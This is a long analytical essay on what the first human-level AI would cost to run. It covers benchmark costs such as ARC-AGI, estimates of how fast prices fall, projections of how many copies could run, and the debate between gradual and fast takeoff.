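The best-known example is a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

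The second setting used 172 times as much compute as the first and cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half. It generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which is about a working year at Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per day of human thought. It took only 11 times as long as the first setting, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3, because much of the extra work could run in parallel.

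ARC Prize did not at first publish a price for the expensive setting. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The expensive setting used about 172 times as much compute, which implies nearly $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize later revised its estimates twice, under different assumptions about OpenAI's price per token, and now lists the cost as $4,560 a puzzle.

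| System | Tested | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and the first system to score above 85% cost around 900 times as much. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for about twice what a person cost. ARC Prize, in a post that Willison quotes, called this a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. If the first system cost $3,000 a puzzle, the lower estimate, the improvement was still about 250-fold.

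The preview was also unavailable to anyone outside OpenAI and its testers. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the released version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at its medium one.

The example has two weaknesses as a guide to human-level AI. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, so part of its score may reflect practice. Later models may have had even more practice, which would exaggerate the fall in cost. ARC Prize suspects they did, because Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it.

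### Ord's argument about the first human-level AI

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked out what this pattern would mean for human-level AI in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a February 2025 paper, and developed it in his later report on the subject. The argument goes as follows:

1. For years, developers improved models mainly by using more compute to train them. The training cluster could then run a vast number of copies of the finished model.
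2. Making models much larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, brought only modest practical gains, so developers began to rely on using more compute at run time.
3. Every tenfold increase in compute per task cuts the number of tasks that the same chips can handle to a tenth, and may raise the cost of each task by up to ten times.
4. If developers reach the human level this way, the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they match.

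Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that a training cluster could run "millions" of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord calculates that if the model needs 100 times as much compute per task, it can do only 1% as many tasks at once. Alternatively, the developer could keep all the copies and run each 100 times slower, at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. The total amount of work is the same either way.

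High running costs would also slow the system's spread. If human-level AI were much cheaper than human labour from the start, its owner could sell its work at a large profit, buy more chips with the money and run more copies. If it cost more than human labour, the owner could hardly begin to expand this way. Ord sees an advantage in this, because policymakers could watch demonstrations and safety researchers could study the system before it transformed the economy.

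Ord's conclusion applies only to extra compute used after release, not in training. He expects extra thinking to help most where a solution is easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming, and where the task would take a person a long time. He also notes that gains often level off after compute has increased by a few factors of ten, so there may be a limit to how expensive a useful first system could be.

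### Denain's reply

In a later essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. Users therefore have to pay for those longer outputs every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, responded to the essay in the organization's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

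Denain agrees with much of this, including that new and harder tasks often cost a lot per use, but he disagrees about how long the cost stays high. He roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charged $50,000 for the job, a tenfold yearly drop would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

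They also disagree about whether developers could avoid the cost by doing more reinforcement learning instead. Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more compute at run time raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Since each tenfold increase in training raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase at run time, Ord estimated that training would need 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more at run time.

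Denain thinks this evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion. The chart has few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from its compute axis. Better training methods can also change the result. In one study, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1. Denain expects that developers have improved their methods considerably since o1, when reinforcement learning was too small a part of the total cost to be worth optimising.

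Ord's concern is mainly the day a system arrives, and Denain's is the period after it, so both could be right. How long the expensive period lasts depends on the gap to be closed:

years until AI is cheaper than a person = log(starting cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose the first human-level AI costs $1,000 for work that a person does in an hour for $100. It would match the person's price after one year if costs fell tenfold a year, or after about 17 months if they fell fivefold a year. Either delay is short, but still very different from having a workforce of millions on the first day.

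### How AI costs compare with wages

AI is already much cheaper than people for ordinary tasks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, costs $1 to $10 to fix a fault in code that would take an engineer an hour. The engineer would earn $50 to $100 for that hour.

OpenAI reported an even larger gap in office work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the company said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 could do the tasks in its GDPval benchmark for less than 1% of what experts cost, and more than 11 times as fast. But these tasks are well specified, GPT-5.2 reached expert level on 70.9% of them, and someone would still have to check the results.

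The gap may be smaller at the limit of what a model can do. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, studied METR's data on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of working at a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour at any length, but a model's rate rises as it approaches its limit:

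| Model | Lower rate per hour of human work | Rate near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, from xAI | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the cost of the best AI performance was rising towards human wages, or even above them. If so, businesses could afford AI for long tasks only some time after a model first completed them.

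Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on the more expensive o1, so the true rates could be several times lower. According to a later analysis of METR's data, posted on an AI discussion forum, a bigger problem is that Ord's method overstates the hourly rate. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches with a fixed spending limit per task. A generous limit raises the horizon partly because it lets the model finish a few tasks that are much longer than the horizon itself. Ord's method divides the limit needed for those long tasks by the shorter horizon.

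In the forum analysis, the median cost of the one-to-two-hour tasks GPT-5 completed was $1.29. For leading models, completed tasks near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. This estimate is probably too low, because models are more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but the error would have to be very large to bring the cost near human wages.

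When the work is very hard, failed attempts can add more to the total cost than successful ones. On a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved one for $218 and another for $247, taking 15 or 16 hours on each. But the full run cost roughly $20,000 and solved only those two, or about $10,000 per solution. Repeated attempts brought the total to five solved problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

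### What a billion dollars a year would buy

The hourly rate greatly affects the size of the workforce. A copy that runs nonstop at human pace works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

| Cost per hour of human work | Hours bought with $1 billion | Equivalent full-time employees | Copies running nonstop at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 billion | 500,000 | 114,000 |
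| $10 | 100 million | 50,000 | 11,400 |
| $100 | 10 million | 5,000 | 1,140 |

The leading AI companies have a workforce of roughly 10,000 people. A billion dollars would buy about five times that workforce at $10 an hour, but only half of it at $100.

Leading developers have much more than a billion dollars to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Even at $100 per hour of work, $40 billion would buy as much work as 200,000 full-time employees do in a year, although Anthropic would have to stop training models and serving customers to spend it all this way.

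So a system that costs as much as a person could still make a large difference to one developer, because the developer could not find 200,000 capable AI researchers to hire with the same money. A system costing $1,000 an hour would provide the equivalent of 20,000 employees on the same budget, which is still more than all the leading companies have now. High running costs would delay AI's effect on the wider economy much more than its effect on AI research, where skilled people are scarce and developers already pay them a great deal.

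### When a better model costs no more

New models do not always cost more to use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also cost 20% less per token. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

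The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finished work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, Astra used only a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same, and it scored two points higher. On the general index, it scored the same as Sol but cost more.

A newer ARC Prize benchmark shows that a system can be expensive compared with people and still be good value compared with earlier systems. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed.

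Yet earlier models could not have reached that score for any amount ARC Prize was willing to spend. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier 2026 model, scored 1.5% at a cost of more than $10,000. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September.

Part of the gain came from the test setup. ARC Prize recorded its highest score when GPT-6 Astra could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model can keep only its own notes, the best score was 62.7% for $26,000. That result is still about 16 times as many points per dollar as Claude Opus 4.8 achieved.

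More reasoning also made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run in the standard setup. It cost about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, it cost nearly $50,000 and scored only 35.2%. Extra reasoning can lower the total cost if it saves a model from making many useless moves.

The cost of running the first human-level AI may depend on whether extra compute could bring the previous model to that level. If the previous model could do a person's whole job given enough attempts, someone would probably pay for those attempts, and the first human-level system would be expensive, like the o3 preview. If no amount of extra compute would be enough, reaching human level would require a better model, which could arrive at an ordinary price. The weaknesses that remain in 2026 look more like the second case, since extra reasoning helps models much less with images than with text.

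## How quickly do running costs fall once a level has been reached?

The first system to reach a new level can cost hundreds of times as much as a person, as the o3 preview did on the ARC puzzles. Published estimates of how fast the cost of that level then falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different things.

### What the studies measured

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), an Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall a year.

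*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in puzzles based on games. The decline also slows with time. The cost of a newly reached level falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

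Their most striking example is the cost of scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could do this for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. The cost had fallen 725-fold, whereas at a steady 13-fold a year it would have fallen only about 47-fold.

Part of the difference arises because the comparison starts when the level was new. If the rate at which costs fall slows smoothly from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, a typical level gets roughly 100 times cheaper in its first 18 months. The remaining gap of about sevenfold probably comes from the choice of example. Costs fall in steps as new models come out, and this comparison runs from an early reasoning model to the release of a very cheap one.

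Epoch AI's 2025 study found a much wider range. It tracked the price per token of models that matched an earlier model's score on six benchmarks, and this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were in the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last. The price of matching GPT-4's score on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored higher for $0.12. Those two prices alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The figure of 40 comes from a line fitted through six models, so the estimate depends noticeably on the method used.

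Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token multiplied by all the tokens that a model uses, including its reasoning. They collected old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to the models that offered the best value when they appeared:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × score + b × date

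The last term shows how the cost changes over time for models with equal scores. Converted into yearly falls, the results were:

| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 means the cost rose, so the software data, with only 13 points, are consistent with no fall in cost.

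The slowest estimates come from studies of the whole market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices, and public benchmark scores to rate models on a single scale of ability. Zhu estimated that the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. In *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices for economy models halve about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models follow no clear trend.

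At the other extreme, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, estimates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The estimate is based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |
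| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level | about 30-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use a lot of them. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why they estimate a slower fall in costs than Epoch AI did in 2025. Their data also leave out the first price cuts of 2023 and include almost ten times as many models for each benchmark as Epoch AI's.

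How fast costs fall also depends on how recently the level was reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. The highest scores were also the most recently reached, so this fits Epoch AI's finding that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level.

Zhu's estimate is low partly because it covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value, whereas a buyer who wants a fixed level of ability can switch whenever a cheaper model appears. This is only part of the explanation, because even the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability fell in price by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. However, seven to 14 models were already above those levels in January 2025, so the steepest part of the fall may have been over.

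A developer that wants to run many copies of a human-level system would look for the cheapest way to do a fixed level of work. Epoch AI's 2026 report and Gundlach and colleagues come closest to measuring how quickly that cost falls, so 5- to 13-fold a year is a reasonable range for the average decline, with faster falls at first.

### What makes a level cheaper?

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into three causes. For chips, they use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year. For competition, they compare all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can run and which therefore sell for little more than the cost of the hardware. They attribute the rest to better algorithms, in a broad sense that covers everything except hardware and profit margins. The factors multiply:

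| Cause | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper to run in several ways, which the study doesn't separate. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on answers and worked solutions produced by a large one. The small model can match the large one on many tasks with far less arithmetic per token. Other models, such as Kimi K2.6, are large but use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

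Another way to cut running costs is to store weights less precisely. At one byte per weight instead of two, chips read half as much from memory for each token, which can nearly double their output when memory speed is the limit. The rounding can make answers slightly worse.

Providers also learn to serve models more efficiently, through larger batches, better reuse of cached context and speculative decoding. These methods don't change the model's answers, so a provider can cut the cost of running an existing model without retraining it.

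The fall in the price of GPT-3-level ability gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes over a longer period. The venture capital firm a16z calculated in 2024 that this price had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 to $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. OpenAI cut GPT-3's own price threefold in 2022. Llama 3.2 3B has about 58 times fewer weights than GPT-3 and needs roughly 58 times less arithmetic per token. Together, the price cut and the smaller model explain a fall of about 175-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly six. Three years of cheaper chips would explain a factor of about three, and lower precision, more efficient serving and lower profit margins would have to explain the remaining factor of two. By this estimate, smaller models account for most of the fall.

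*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It measures the expected cost of getting a correct answer and finds that new models are the main source of savings. Common techniques for improving answers at run time, such as taking a majority vote among several attempts, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

In Zhu's data, the price of any given model fell only about 7% a year. Buyers got more for their money mainly because new models offered more ability at a similar price. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

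GPT-6.2 Sol recently matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That is a fall of 85% in under three months, faster than Epoch AI's figure of 66% every three months for newly reached levels. Chips get only about 9% cheaper in that time, so nearly all of the saving must have come from changes to the model, to how OpenAI runs it, or to OpenAI's profit margin.

### How far can the data be trusted?

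These studies measure prices, but a developer running its own copies pays the running cost, which can fall at a different rate. Suppose a developer charges $30 a task for the first model at a new level, and the model costs $10 a task to run. A year later, competition has forced the price down to $3, and the cost is $2. The price has fallen tenfold but the cost only fivefold. On the first day, the developer could have run three times as many copies as we would estimate from the price, but the number of copies would then grow more slowly.

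Subsidies and discounts could distort the figures too. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be funding part of the fall in price. If losses per task have grown, prices have fallen faster than costs. Zhu points out that large customers often get discounts that don't appear in list prices. If those discounts have grown, the prices these customers pay have fallen faster than list prices.

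Developers can also tune models for well-known benchmarks, or train them on text that contains the questions. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks used to place older and newer models on one scale of ability, and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 40% a year to about 29%, and the interval around the lower estimate included no fall. This matters for every study that uses benchmark scores, because a small model tuned for the test or trained on its questions looks like a cheaper version of a large one.

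How quickly costs fall is less certain for hard, open-ended work. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's data, costs on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Another reader of the summary argued that in real use, people also pay for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected that total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. But Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's study, so this is weak evidence against Epoch AI's result.

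A cheaper replacement for human-level AI would also be harder to build than one that matches an earlier model on any of these benchmarks, because it would have to match the original at everything. Suppose one small model matches the original at mathematics for a hundredth of the cost and another matches it at programming for a fiftieth, but nothing cheaper matches its judgement. Developers could use the small models for some tasks, but they would still need the original for the rest. A broad index, such as the one on which GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, is a better guide than a single test to whether a cheaper model could replace the original, although a strength in one skill can offset a weakness in another.

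### How quickly would copies multiply?

The fall in cost makes it possible to estimate how fast the number of copies would grow after the first human-level AI arrived:

copies after *t* years = copies on the first day × (yearly growth in budget × yearly fall in cost)^*t*

Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. A developer that can afford to run 10,000 copies on the first day could run 39 times as many, or 390,000, a year later if its budget triples and the cost of running a copy falls 13-fold. The table shows the number of copies if the cost falls at other rates, again with the budget tripling each year.

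| Yearly fall in cost | Copies after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 15,000 | 23,000 | 51,000 |
| 5-fold | 20,000 | 39,000 | 150,000 |
| 10-fold | 23,000 | 55,000 | 300,000 |
| 13-fold | 25,000 | 62,000 | 390,000 |
| 30-fold | 31,000 | 95,000 | 900,000 |

The last row may be the best guide to a completely new level. If costs fall 66% in the first quarter and the rate then slows as Epoch AI found, they fall about 30- to 40-fold in the first year. At that pace, a system that initially cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same as the person after about seven months.

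However, the supply of chips also limits the number of copies, and sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If one developer's computing power grew at that rate and better algorithms cut the compute needed for each task to a third, as in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, 10,000 copies would become only 75,000 in a year. This estimate is more conservative because it leaves out any fall in profit margins, which makes AI cheaper for customers but doesn't let a chip run more copies. It may be too low for a newly reached level, where algorithms probably improve faster than average.

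Copies could also spread beyond the developer's chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. If human-level AI followed the same pattern, people could run it at home about a year after it first appeared in a data centre.

### Months later or on the first day

With a large surplus of hardware, a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the first day. Without one, it would have to wait to reach that number, but perhaps not for long. If the number of copies grows 39-fold a year, a surplus that multiplies the starting number by 39 saves one year of waiting. A 1,000-fold surplus, which took 20 years to build up in the worked example of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, saves less than two years. At the more cautious growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, it saves about three and a half.

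Going from 10,000 copies to a million would take about 15 months if the number grew 39-fold a year, and about 27 months if it grew 7.5-fold. Ord sees time to prepare as an advantage of high running costs, and that wait would still give policymakers and researchers some of it.

The growth might not be smooth, though, because the price of an existing model hardly changes. The number of copies could stay near 10,000 for several months, then rise several-fold when a cheaper successor came out. With the same budget, a successor that cut costs as much as GPT-6.2 Sol did would raise the number from 10,000 to about 67,000 on its release day. A developer could shorten the wait to weeks by starting to train the smaller successor before releasing the larger model.

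## Does gradual scaling prevent an overhang?

The spare-hardware argument assumes that when the first human-level AI is ready, the chips that could run it are not already running similar systems. This is true in Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, where hardware keeps improving during years of failed attempts to write the software. If developers instead reach human level by releasing a slightly better model every few months, the chips will already be running the previous model.

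### Replacing a near-equal

AI Impacts calls the idea that easy copying would cause a jump "deployment scaling". Building the first advanced AI takes a huge research effort, but copying it takes almost none. One system could quickly be copied a vast number of times, and the world's total intelligence would seem to jump.

AI Impacts replies that almost every product costs far more to develop than to reproduce, and software most of all. The developer of a new audio player can put it on millions of computers, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse audio player. People also switch gradually, because the player they have still works. If easy copying alone caused jumps, they would be common in the history of software.

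Suppose a developer's chips do 100 units of useful work a day with its current model, and a new model does 30% more on the same hardware. On release day, output rises from 100 to 130. If the chips had been idle, output would have risen from 0 to 130. The new model is equally good and runs in as many copies in both cases, so the jumps differ only because of what the chips were doing the day before.

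Running more copies of both models doesn't change the ratio between their outputs. If the new model does 30% more work on one chip, it does 30% more on a million chips. The absolute gain is a million times larger, but so is the old model's output. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but can hardly create one.

The same reply applies to the compute left over from training, since a cluster that can run many copies of a new model could also have run many copies of the previous one. AI Impacts thinks a jump would require developers to find either a design much better than usual or a first working design that was already very powerful.

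AI Impacts accepts that if someone had developed human-level software when it first made this argument, the software could have spread quickly and caused a discontinuity, because it would have been much better than anything computers were then doing. But the software would have been far ahead of earlier systems before anyone copied it, and copying would only have spread the effect.

The reply that gradual scaling prevents an overhang compares the new system with the previous one, not with people. Existing chips could still run millions of human-equivalent workers on the first day of human-level AI. With gradual progress, millions of slightly less able workers would have been running the day before.

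Amplification matters when the old system ran on only some of the hardware:

growth in output = gain per chip × (chips running the new system ÷ chips that ran the old one)

The table shows the result if the new system spreads to all the available chips.

| Gain per chip | Old system ran on all chips | On half | On a quarter | On a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
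| 10-fold | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

A small improvement can still produce a large rise in output if the previous system was using only a tenth of the chips and the new one quickly gets the rest. Gradual scaling therefore prevents an overhang only if each system is only slightly better than the last and the last one was already using most of the hardware.

### Do weaker systems come first?

The best-known case for gradual improvement is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He concludes that someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it will already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as full AGI would.

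Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", although it means that AI affects the world sooner. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Human evolution seems to count against Christiano's view, since chimpanzees have brains similar to people's but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could change suddenly as a side effect. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to improve more smoothly.

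In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the essay passage by passage. He agrees that every powerful system has a precursor, but denies that the precursor has nearly as much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their aeroplane. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top Go players, added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in Go.

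Yudkowsky also thinks that rules and institutions would stop weaker AI from transforming the economy. AI that can drive a car has little effect if officials won't allow it on the road. He expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to get around such barriers.

If he is right, chips could be fully occupied running a predecessor that shares most of the new system's design but achieves far less. Replacing that predecessor with the new system would raise output almost as much as filling an empty data centre with it.

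So far, people have put weaker systems to work quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. This supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems find buyers. But his larger prediction, that they transform the world economy first, is still untested, because the economy is growing far slower than 19% a year.

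### A model in which copies and ability grow together

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a numerical model of the gradual view. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) uses it to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year.

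Each milestone requires AI that can do the tasks and enough compute to run copies in place of everyone who does them now. The model works as follows:

1. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute in the largest training run with the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, each operation counts double.
2. It assumes that AI able to do every cognitive task needs far more effective compute than AI able to do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.
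3. Spending on training, better chips and better algorithms gradually close this gap.
4. As AI takes over more tasks, it also takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes the gap close faster.

As a simple estimate, if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. Accounting for AI's help with research shortens this to about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. When he runs his model many times with different assumptions, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

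In this model, there is already useful AI software to run on the available hardware before AI reaches human level. When AI can do 40% of cognitive tasks, copies of it can be put to work on that 40%, and the next version replaces them and can do a little more. The AI workforce may be enormous by the time AI can do every task, but it will have grown along with AI's abilities.

Davidson also explains how spare hardware could shrink before human-level AI arrives. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his companion post from the same year, suggests that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the leading models. Developers could use those chips to get more out of weaker systems, for example by having a model reason at length or make many attempts. That might automate AI research much sooner and bring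 AGI forward by about five years. With a large surplus, the first human-level AI would therefore tend to arrive earlier and use more of the hardware, as OpenAI's o3 preview did on the ARC puzzles.

A reader commenting on the post argued that copies could be scarce at first. If one AGI needed 250 machines costing $100 million in total and did the work of ten people, its owners would have to spend huge sums on chips before it changed much, which would give everyone else a warning. The reply was that, in the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about 10 trillion times as much compute as running one for a human working year.

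At that ratio, the compute for one training run could do more than 1,000 years of work for every person alive, and copies would never be scarce. Current models are far from this. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion, which is roughly 750,000 working years at Epoch AI's estimate of the pace of human thought. The difference is largely due to Davidson's assumption that AGI needs an extremely large training run. If it needs a much smaller one, the number of copies could matter more than his model implies.

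Gradual progress could still be very fast. Even without a discontinuity, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year. He gives only about a 6% chance of a jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But his model assumes that AI improves continuously with compute and research, so it cannot show that progress will be smooth. It also leaves out delays in putting AI to use, which could mean that hardware is doing other work when a much better system arrives.

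Davidson's scale also shows that AI had taken over little of the economy by 2026. He estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to the world economy, and automating 20% about $10 trillion. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $45 billion by May. Revenue understates the benefit to customers, but AI is still far from full automation.

### Are the chips busy?

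In the spring of 2026, customers had good reason to think that AI companies were using every chip they had. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic made the allowance run down faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video service, as Codex reached four million developers a week.

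Lennart Heim, the policy researcher interviewed in the article, explains why suppliers could not make more. Software companies are used to growing 10- or 100-fold at short notice, but the companies that make chips and power equipment are not. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built factories without the customers to keep them about 80% full. Memory was also in short supply, and the few companies able to build memory factories had no free capacity.

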